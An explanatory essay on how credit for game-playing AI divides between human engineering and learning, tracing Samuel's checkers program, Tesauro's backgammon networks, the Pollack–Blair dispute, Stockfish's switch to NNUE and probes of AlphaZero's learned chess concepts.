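# How much of game AI's success comes from human engineering and how much from learning

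## Where human knowledge enters a game-playing program

A game-playing program takes in the state of a game and chooses a move. Researchers have written such programs since the 1950s, first for board games like checkers and chess and later for video games, partly because games have fixed rules and clear results. Programs now beat the strongest human players at chess and Go. All of them combine knowledge that people wrote into them with knowledge that they learned from data or practice. The question is how much of their success comes from each source.

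Forecasters care about this because a method that learns for itself may carry over to new tasks with little extra work, while one that relies on experts needs their help each time, so the two suggest different speeds of AI progress. *What does AI's success at game playing tell us?* raises a related doubt about the familiar story of AI mastering one game after another by asking how general-purpose the winning algorithms are.

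### From a position to a move

Classical programs for chess, checkers and Othello share a simple design that combines a search function with an evaluation function (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores how good a position is.

Suppose that in a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), X holds the centre and the bottom-right corner, O holds the two top corners, and X is to move. The program's input is a list of nine squares, each marked X, O or empty. This is a raw input because it encodes the position without any judgement about what matters. From the list, the program computes a feature, which is a quantity that describes the position. In this example, the feature is the number of lines still open to X (those with no O on them) minus the number still open to O. It is hand-crafted because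 a person chose it, knowing that open lines matter for winning. It also serves as the whole evaluation function.

X has three open lines whatever it plays next. If X takes the top-middle square, O keeps one open line and the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The evaluation function also gives 2 to the left-middle square and the bottom-left corner, although either move lets O win immediately by completing the top row. If the program searches one reply further, it tries every O reply to each X move, counts a completed line as a loss, and assumes that O will pick the reply that is worst for X (a rule called minimax). Four of X's five possible moves then count as losses, so the program plays the fifth, the block at the top middle, which scores 0.

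Nothing in this program is learned. A full search to the end of the game would make even the feature unnecessary, but chess and Go are far too large for that, so the evaluation function has to carry real knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the chess program Stockfish did it at the time. The program turned a position *s* into a long list of hand-crafted features φ(*s*), multiplied each by a weight *w*, and added up the results:

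v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw

In a standard example of a hand-written evaluation function, people chose the features but tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically.

### Learning from labels, rewards and self-play

When a program learns from labelled examples, someone supplies positions paired with the right answer, such as the move a master played. Training then adjusts the program's parameters to bring its answers closer to those labels.

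Reinforcement learning does not need the labels. The program acts and receives a reward, such as +1 for a win, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. This is difficult because the reward may arrive dozens of moves after the move that led to it.

Self-play means that the program trains on games against itself or its earlier versions. It needs no human games, and its opponent gets stronger as it does. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which combines self-play with reinforcement learning. It starts with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and the numbers are random at first. Each game's result counts as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training moves the network's predicted result closer to the actual one, and its move preferences closer to those the search produced. During training, the network comes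 to compute internal quantities that nobody chose. Together they form a learned representation, which serves the same purpose as open lines did in noughts and crosses.

### Seven places where people put knowledge in

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, with no domain knowledge except the rules. The psychologist Marcus (2018) thought this overstated. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, he treated a system's ability as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge and experience, and argued that the first three were well above zero in DeepMind's Go programs. A somewhat finer list is useful for games, because some parts of a program can be designed by hand while others are learned.

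Human knowledge first enters a program through its input. Stockfish received features for king safety and pawn structure, while AlphaZero received grids that encode the board according to the basic rules only. Human knowledge also enters through the structure of the network, which is easy to overlook. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. This suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it suits chess less well, since a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank.

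Human knowledge also enters through the search and the simulator it depends on. The simulator is code that applies the rules to compute the board position after any move. AlphaZero had the exact rules and used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines of play instead of trying every move. Marcus stresses that programmers built this search in and that none of it came from training.

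Designers also decide what counts as doing well. AlphaZero's reward depends only on whether it wins, draws or loses, which is about as simple as a reward can be. In a long video game, an untrained program might never win by chance and would then never receive a reward, so designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as destroying an enemy building. This is called reward shaping, and each added reward reflects a human opinion about what leads to winning.

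Human knowledge also enters through records of human games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from professional games as well as from self-play. The paper also describes how designers chose the actions for OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a team battle video game. The agent picked an ability, a target, an offset and a short delay as a single action, whereas a human player has to produce the same effect with key presses and imprecise mouse movements.

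The last place human knowledge enters is the surrounding code. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used databases of openings and endgames to choose moves in those phases with little calculation. With language models, this code is called the harness. It supplies the model with observations, memory and tools, and turns the model's text into a legal action. The person who writes it can include a good deal of game knowledge without changing the model.

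A program's reputation can be a poor guide to how much was built into it. Marcus observed that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had less built in than its Go programs. The Atari system worked from the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, with no built-in rules or tree search. He inferred that the Go programs owed part of their strength to the extra structure. This is plausible, but it assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this and failed, but he had no result to support his suspicion.

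### Measuring strength and taking parts away

Settling such a dispute takes a scale of playing strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, where R stands for a rating:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If A leads by 200 rating points, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76, which is about 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 rating points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

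The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to a pool of opponents. The formula is also an approximation. Berg tested it in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* on about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 between chess engines. It was fairly accurate, although it leaves out the advantage of playing White, which is about 35 points among people. Against much weaker opponents, strong human players scored a little less than the formula predicts, while strong engines scored more. Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the scale in top-level chess compared with Go, so a 100-point gain is not the same achievement in both games.

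Given a scale for measuring performance, a researcher can run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the loss. A match between two different programs does not isolate the effect of one part. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, but the two programs differed in features, evaluation, search method and hardware, so the score does not show which difference mattered.

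Even a clean ablation can be hard to interpret when the parts of a program interact. Suppose adding search to a weak program gains 100 Elo points, adding a trained network gains 200, and adding both gains 600. The additional 300 points are an interaction, which appears only when both parts are present. Removing search from the full program would lose 400 points and removing the network would lose 500, so the two losses add up to 900, more than the whole gain. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Compute-equivalent gain instead expresses an improvement as the factor of extra computing power that would match it.

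### Samuel's checkers program

In July 1959 Arthur Samuel published an account of a checkers program that ran on an IBM 704 and improved with practice. He saw two routes to machine learning. One starts with a randomly connected network and trains it by reward and punishment, which should produce general-purpose learners. The other builds a highly organised system that can learn only certain things and must be reprogrammed for each new application. Samuel took the second route because the networks people could build or simulate then were tiny compared with those of animals.

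Samuel estimated that exploring checkers completely would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. So his program looked only a few moves ahead, further when captures were pending, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of terms, much as Stockfish would decades later. He first tried abstract scoring schemes that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none of them worked. He then wrote terms himself, including one that counted the kings on eight central squares and another that counted the men with only empty squares around them. His list had 38 terms, of which 27 were simple and the rest were logical combinations of pairs.

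The program used 16 of the 38 terms at a time, and it learned which to use and how to weight them. Two versions, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha revised its weights during a game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. For each revision, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with a new score from looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, terms that had counted in favour of the earlier position gained weight. Alpha used the new score as its target because a score from further ahead is usually more reliable. A term that repeatedly had the weakest correlation with these corrections went to the back of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. When Alpha kept losing, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from a set of weights that wasn't working.

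In a first run of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. Amateurs who played the program partway through called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel then changed the procedure in four important ways and used the results of the first run to choose the starting terms for a second. Over the first 28 games of that run, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned against comparing the two runs strictly, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating some of the time. The second run did give clear evidence of learning, since after 13 or 14 games the program found that many terms had started with the wrong sign. Samuel judged the resulting program a better-than-average player.

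Samuel kept control of a good deal. He fixed the term for piece advantage outside the learning process, including its sign and the rate of three men for two kings. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would only have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. The fixed term also kept the program from settling on a useless measure, such as the number of squares on the board. This could otherwise have happened because Alpha learned by making its own scores agree with one another, and a score that never changes always agrees with itself. Samuel's repairs between runs were also human contributions, although they don't appear in the list of terms. But he refused to give the program standard openings, and when it followed published games, he gave no weight to the presumption that the masters' moves were the best.

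Samuel had to supply the list of terms himself. He wanted the program to generate them, but no satisfactory scheme existed. He also could not define some concepts that expert players seemed to use, so these were left out of the program. His later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, replaced the weighted sum with what he called signature tables and reported much better play, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

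### What a match against a human measures

Samuel tested his program against people, and many later teams aimed to beat a human champion. The two sides in such a match seldom face the same task. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be uneven: inputs, actions, experience, prior knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense.

The first two hardly matter for board games. AlphaGo needed a person to enter the position and place its stones, but a camera and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player. They matter more in video games. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent could read the health and attack value of every unit in sight at once, whereas a human has to click on the units one by one. Its designers gave it a nominal reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a human, yet the researcher Mike Cook still saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that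 looked impossible for people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches while it could see the whole map except the areas that the game hides. The developers then made it move a camera as a human must, and it lost a live match to one of the same two players. A single match is not enough to measure how much the wider view had helped, but any advantage it gave came from human engineering rather than learning.

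Experience is harder to equalise. Canaan and colleagues ask whether the human and the machine have spent the same time on the game, under the same conditions, and what to do about time spent on similar games. A lifetime of experience outside games favours the human, who can guess at first sight that a coin is worth collecting and a fire is worth avoiding.

They conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and that success in any one game cannot establish human-level intelligence. They do not dismiss results that fall short of this strict standard. In their experience, once a program reaches a significant benchmark, follow-up research often makes it less reliant on human expertise.

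## Backgammon: the same features with two ways of learning

Around 1990 Gerald Tesauro of IBM built two backgammon programs. Neurogammon learned from moves that human experts preferred, and TD-Gammon learned from games against itself. Tesauro tried both ways of learning with and without hand-crafted features, and tested each version against the same opponent.

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. The win is a gammon, which counts double, if the opponent has not taken any off. Much of the skill is in obstructing the opponent. Landing on a lone opposing checker (a blot) sends it back to the far end of the board, and two or more checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there.

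The dice make deep search impractical. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Tesauro's first networks looked only at the positions that each legal move would produce, scored them, and chose the move with the best score. Their results therefore depend almost entirely on the evaluation function, which makes it easier to divide credit between human engineering and learning.

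### Learning from an expert's choices

Neurogammon grew out of the network described in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989). That network was trained on about 3,200 positions. Tesauro, a strong player, scored the relevant moves in each position from −100 to +100. The network's input combined a raw encoding of the board with eight hand-crafted features. Some were simple counts, such as the number of points a player held in the home board. Others took more calculation, such as the chance that the opponent would hit a blot or that a trapped checker would escape from behind a blockade.

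The best of these networks won about 59% of its games against Gammontool, an intermediate-level program from Sun Microsystems. A network without the eight features won only 41%, the largest drop from any change that Tesauro and Sejnowski tried. They had expected the features to matter because the danger to a blot depends on checkers across most of the board, and a network might need an impractical number of examples to learn to calculate it.

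Human knowledge also went into the choice of examples. At one stage the network strengthened its home board in positions where it should have hit a blot. Adding one corrected position made no difference, because many other examples favored the same kind of move. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to create about 20 positions of this type before the network learned the exception.

For Neurogammon, Tesauro kept the mix of raw input and features but changed the training. He showed the network two possible moves at a time and trained it to pick the one the expert preferred (*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*). Neurogammon won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad in London and, according to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), was the first learning program to win a tournament.

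### Learning from its own games

TD-Gammon learned by self-play. In the simplest version, the network's output is an estimate of White's chance of winning. To spread the credit for a result over the positions that led to it, Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, used an algorithm by Richard Sutton called TD(λ), which changes the network's weights after every move:

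Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w P_k

Here w stands for all the network's weights, and Δw_t is their change at step t. P_t and P_{t+1} are the network's estimates at steps t and t+1, and the difference between them is the error it learns from. The gradient ∇_w P_k is how much the estimate at step k would rise if each weight rose slightly. The algorithm uses it to determine which weights to change and in which direction. The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

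Suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. The difference is +0.10, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for the position just before the move. It also raises the estimates for the two positions before that one, with strengths of 0.7 for the later and 0.49 for the earlier. When the game ends, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces P_{t+1}. Over many games, information about results spreads back from the last positions to earlier ones. Samuel's checkers program had learned in a similar way, but from features he supplied.

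Tesauro did not expect this to work on the full game. A network with random weights plays so badly that its games can last thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 for competent players. He ran the experiment mainly to have a baseline for more sensible methods.

Even after training, the network's estimates of the chance of winning were typically off by about 10 percentage points, although good and bad moves often differ by 1 point or less. Such errors need not lead to bad moves. In an example Tesauro gave, move A wins with a probability of 0.846 and move B with 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 for A and 0.843 for B is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right one. The positions a player chooses between on any turn are very similar, so the network tends to misjudge them all by a similar amount, and the errors largely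 cancel when it compares them.

### Without the features

In the raw-input experiments, the network received 198 numbers that described where the checkers were and whose turn it was. The best network had 40 hidden units, the values a network computes between input and output. It trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It then won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, compared with 65% for Neurogammon. In 10,000 games against each other, the network and Neurogammon came out even. Boyan (1992) implemented the method independently and confirmed Tesauro's results.

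Tesauro estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against Gammontool, a decent intermediate player 60% and an expert 75%. Before training, the network had won about 1% of its games against Gammontool. So self-play had replaced both the expert's labels and the expert's features, and the program was as strong as the one that had used them.

Tesauro also separated the effect of the labels from that of the features. He trained networks with the same raw input on more than 15,000 positions that a human expert had labelled. The best of them won 59.4% against Gammontool but lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. On 500 test positions, however, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's move more often than the self-taught ones, so agreement with an expert was a poor guide to which network would win.

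Tesauro thought the expert-trained networks had picked up a human style built on blocking, which led them into complicated positions they could not evaluate well. A self-taught network might never discover that style, but it learns to handle the positions its own style produces. This explanation fits the games he watched, but he did not test it separately.

When Tesauro examined the weights of the best self-taught network, he found patterns that a backgammon player could recognise. One hidden unit seemed to track who was ahead in the race, and another the chances of a successful attack. Samuel had wanted a program that could generate its own terms. Tesauro's finding is limited evidence that this network did, since it rests on one expert's reading of two units out of 40.

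Tesauro called this approach "knowledge-free", apart from the rules. That is fair about strategy, but he had chosen the encoding carefully. It used separate inputs for one checker on a point (a blot) and for two (a safe point). In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), he explained that simple rules such as "blots are bad" need only a weighted sum of these inputs. The network learned such rules in its first few thousand games, which already made it better than a typical human beginner. He suspected that a weighted sum of raw inputs would be much less useful in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

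### With the features added back

Tesauro then gave the self-taught network all of Neurogammon's features in addition to the raw input. Tesauro, in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, reported that the best such network won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. That fills the last cell of a two-by-two table of games won against Gammontool:

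| | Raw input | Raw input plus features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

The hand-crafted features added 5.6 points with expert labels and 6.8 with self-play. Self-play added 6.8 points with raw input and 8 with the features. The self-play network had found useful quantities of its own, but the hand-crafted features still helped it about as much as they had helped the expert-trained networks. The 1.2-point interaction between self-play and the features is too small to mean much, since each figure from Tesauro's 10,000-game tests may be off by about a point.

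The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features, because the network that won 73% was also larger and trained for longer. It had 80 hidden units and played over 300,000 games, which took more than a month of computing. Some of its advantage must come from size. In a later retest, raw-input networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 56.4%, 61.9% and 65.5% against Gammontool. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, another doubling would have added two or three points, which leaves four or five for the features. A raw-input network with 80 hidden units would settle the question, but Tesauro reported none.

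The table also covers only part of the game. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Gammontool's routine played out the game for both. This helped the self-taught networks, which raced rather poorly.

The features made a much larger difference in Tesauro and Sejnowski's 1989 ablation, where removing them lowered performance by 18 points. Those networks had learned from about 3,200 positions with an earlier training method. An expert-trained network that used comparison training and about five times as many positions reached 59.4% on raw input alone, less than 6 points below Neurogammon. The systems differ in other ways too, but the likeliest explanation is that better training let the network learn some of what the features had supplied. The measured value of a feature in an ablation therefore depends on how well the rest of the system learns.

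### Matches against top players

The networks with features became TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors. Tesauro summarised three sets of games against leading human players, scored in points because gammons and doubled stakes make some games worth more than others:

| Version | Games | Net result | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
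| 2.1 | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

All three versions had the hand-crafted features, so adding them cannot explain the improvement after 1.0. Version 2.0 trained for much longer and used a two-ply search, which considers the opponent's replies as well as the program's own move. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) attributes the latest version's near-champion level to adding hand-crafted features to the input, but the search and extra training also contributed.

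The scores are also too close together to prove much by themselves. Even if every game were worth a single point, luck would typically shift the total over 40 games by about six points. The players' opinions are better evidence that the program had improved. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game to the best humans, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of them. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought the program's positional judgement was far better than his own.

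Tesauro added a routine to handle the doubling cube, which a player uses to offer to double the stakes, instead of including it in the learning process. The routine put the network's estimates into a theoretical formula from the 1970s.

Self-play, however, found moves that expert labels could not have taught. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by leaving a blot on a valuable point, hoping to secure it on the next turn, and a network trained on expert games from the 1980s would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers more highly. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, some top players tried the move in tournaments, and by 1995 it had almost entirely replaced the old one.

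### The learning algorithm or the game

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University doubted that temporal-difference learning deserved the credit. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they replaced it with hill-climbing, about the simplest method they could find. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all initially set to zero. In each round they made a challenger by adding random noise to the current champion's weights. The two played a few pairs of games, with the same dice rolls for both games in a pair. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Later rounds required five wins out of six, then seven out of eight.

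After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best network won about 45%. They believed that Tesauro's 1992 networks were about as good, so they concluded that his learning method had given some advantage but was not essential. An earlier version of their paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, had called the method "non-essential" without mentioning an advantage.

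Pollack and Blair credited two other things, self-play and the game itself. They tested self-play by training networks against fixed opponents taken from three stages of their first run. These networks all did worse than one whose opponent was always the current champion. A network soon had little left to learn from a weak fixed opponent, and at first it lost to a strong one too often to make progress. Self-play kept the chance of winning near 50% throughout.

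Their evidence about the game is less direct. They sampled positions from their network's games and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit or block each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost any move could still affect the result, whereas in many games an early mistake leaves a player with nothing to gain from playing well. This is a plausible reason why backgammon suits self-play, but they didn't try their method on any other game. Tesauro had already made similar points, noting that the dice force a self-taught program to explore many kinds of position and ensure that even random play eventually ends.

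The weak step in Pollack and Blair's argument was the comparison with Tesauro's 1992 networks, which had never played Pubeval. Tesauro's *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) reported the results of that test. His network with 20 hidden units, the same number as theirs, won 55.7% of its games, the one with 40 won 60.2%, and even the one with 10 won 50.7%. The comparison slightly favoured Pollack and Blair, because their network had an extra input to signal that the game had become a race, and because Tesauro's had learned to play for gammons, which gained it nothing in a test that counted only wins. Tesauro estimated that his 20-unit network was roughly 400 to 550 points stronger than theirs on the rating scale that backgammon players use, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

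Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function, a weighted sum of the inputs in which each checker's value doesn't depend on the rest of the board. Pubeval is made of two such functions, so a network that had learned anything more should have been able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best result was 41%, and the weights were still very small when progress stopped. With weights that small, the hidden units compute little more than a weighted sum. He offered the linear explanation as a working hypothesis, and did not know whether hill-climbing would fail permanently or only needed far more time. The hypothesis does not extend to evolutionary methods in general, since the best player in *GP-Gammon* (2005), which evolved whole programs, won 58% against Pubeval.

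Tesauro's retest refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar strength. For networks of the same size, temporal-difference learning scored 11 to 16 points higher against Pubeval. But Pollack and Blair's broader point partly holds. A crude method with no expert labels and almost no features went from winning no games against Pubeval to winning 40% or more, so self-play in backgammon can greatly improve even a weak learning method. They argued that researchers should test a new method's task and input encoding with the weakest possible algorithm before crediting the method. The advice is sound, although their own algorithm needed some human help. They decided when to make the winning requirements stricter by watching the first run. When they repeated the run ten times with the same timing, only one network was competitive. All ten succeeded once the timing depended on how often challengers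 were winning.

This dispute concerned the learned part of the program, and neither side tested the hand-crafted features. Every version of TD-Gammon from 1.0 on used both the raw board and Neurogammon's features. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon with shallow lookahead surpassed the best human players, and at least two neural-network programs by other developers also appeared to be superhuman. None of the raw-input networks in Tesauro's papers of the 1990s came close to that level, but he gave none of them the search or the longer training that the later versions received.

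## Chess: from hand-written evaluation to a small neural network

Dice make deep search impractical in backgammon, but chess has none. For decades, chess programmers used fast search to compensate for weaknesses in their hand-written evaluation functions. Deep Blue is the best-known example. When it beat Kasparov in 1997, it could examine 200 million positions a second on 480 specialised processors, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

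When Deep Blue's team planned this hardware, they estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. By that estimate, going from one processor to 480 would add about 540 points. The real gain must have been smaller, because processors that share a search repeat some of each other's work. Kasparov's defeat is good evidence of what special hardware could do for a hand-built program, but weak evidence about learning. Special hardware was also not the only way to reach that level. Thompson and colleagues cite a later test which found that a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on a single 100-megahertz PC from 1994.

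### How Stockfish's network works

Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, makes it much easier to separate the contribution of engineering from that of learning. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions, so they can measure the effect of replacing a single part. On 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation function. They call it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programs for shogi (Japanese chess) used the design first.

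Stockfish's search evaluates an enormous number of positions on an ordinary processor, so a large network like AlphaZero's would slow it down far too much. NNUE avoids most of the computation because one move changes very little on the board.

The network receives only basic facts about the position, in a form that people chose carefully. Each input combines the square of one side's king with the type, colour and square of another piece. For example, one input is 1 if White's king is on g1 and a black knight is on f4, and 0 otherwise. The original design has 64 squares for the king, ten kinds of other piece (five in each colour) and 64 squares for that piece, which makes 40,960 inputs for each king. At most 30 of them are 1 at any time, since a game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings. With this encoding, training can give a black knight a different value when it stands near White's king,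 without anyone having to specify that value by hand.

The first layer adds up one list of weights for each input that is 1:

a = b + Σ W_i (over every input i that equals 1)

Here a is the layer's output, W_i is the list of weights that belongs to input i, and b is a fixed list of starting values. Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3. The input for the knight on g1 changes from 1 to 0, and the input for the knight on f3 changes from 0 to 1. The program doesn't need to add up 30 lists again. It takes the old result, subtracts one list and adds another:

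a_new = a_old − W_(knight on g1) + W_(knight on f3)

A capture takes one more subtraction, to remove the captured piece. A king move takes more work because it changes every input tied to that king, so the program must compute that king's sum from scratch. The later layers are small enough to recompute for every position. Even with these incremental updates, the network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki.

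The developers train the network on positions labelled by an engine (a chess program) rather than by people. The engine searches each position to a moderate depth and records the resulting score as the label. Training then adjusts the network's weights until it gives nearly the same score without searching. Samuel's checkers program had similarly corrected its evaluation towards a score found by looking further ahead.

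Human knowledge can still enter through these labels. If the engine that produces the scores uses a hand-written evaluation, the network learns to imitate some of its judgements. This became less of a concern when the developers began working with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach and learns from self-play. The collaboration improved the network in Stockfish 14, and by Stockfish 18 the developers could train on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. Much of the chess knowledge in Stockfish's network therefore comes from what Leela learned through self-play.

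### Adding the network and deleting the old evaluation

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%. This is a gain of 93 Elo points, with an error of about 2. In 40,000 games with eight threads and twice as much time, the gain was 89 points.

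These figures already reflect the slower search. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, mentions a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the processor's speed adds about 60 points. If halving the speed lowered Stockfish's rating by about that much, the better evaluation must have added about 150 points. The rule is rough, though, and matches between two versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the difference between them.

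At first the developers kept both evaluations. *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (Next Chess Move, 2020) records a change later on 6 August that restricted the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material. In other positions, Stockfish used the hand-written evaluation, which was faster. The developers froze that code. They thought they might still get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they got none.

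By 2023 Stockfish used the hand-written evaluation only in positions where one side was so far ahead in material that accuracy hardly mattered. The developers then deleted it, which removed about a quarter of Stockfish's code. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), a build from 11 July, includes the deletion. In a note that appears in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers called the deleted evaluation "probably the best of its class". They reported that removing it lowered Stockfish's strength by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each, with errors of about 1 point.

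As in backgammon, the measured value of the hand-written part depends on the rest of the program. Before August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions only with hand-written code. In a 2023 ablation, the same code added about 2 points, which came from its speed. A researcher who ran only that ablation could easily conclude that decades of expert work on evaluation had contributed almost nothing to computer chess.

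Tesauro's features had kept more of their value alongside a learned evaluation than Stockfish's hand-written terms did, probably in part because he fed them into the network, which could learn to use them. Stockfish switched between two complete evaluations, so its network could never build on the hand-written terms.

The deletion also left a good deal of human design in place. Stockfish still relied on a search that people had written and tuned, and on inputs that people had organised around the king because they expected this to help.

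### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A learned evaluation that can replace a hand-written one may compute some of the same quantities. Tesauro had found two recognisable hidden units by examining his network's weights by hand. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such quantities systematically in a much larger network. AlphaZero is a good subject because it was trained without human games, so it could not have copied human ideas from its training data.

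McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version with hand-written scores for things like king safety, mobility and threats. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned.

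AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers (called activations) for a position. To test whether a concept is present in a layer, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe leaves AlphaZero unchanged and finds the weights that bring g(z) as close as possible to the concept's true value, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one might learn to compute the concept on its own.

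For most concepts that take a range of values, the training set had 100,000 positions from human games. McGrath and colleagues then tested each probe on 30,000 others and measured its accuracy as:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is a position's true value for the concept, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on random numbers. The comparison with the raw input matters because the board already contains all the information needed to compute these concepts, so a successful probe is interesting only if the network has made the concept easier to read than it was on the board.

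Many concepts passed this test. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe for Stockfish 8's total score had an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was computing some of the opponent's possible moves without the search.

Most of this knowledge appeared early in the million-step training run. The accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second run gave very similar results. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation from a handful of Stockfish's concepts at different points in training. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful from 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best fitted AlphaZero's evaluation were close to those in chess books.

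The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached similar conclusions by looking at samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The version from 16,000 steps understood material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the one from 32,000 understood it well. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in judging king safety.

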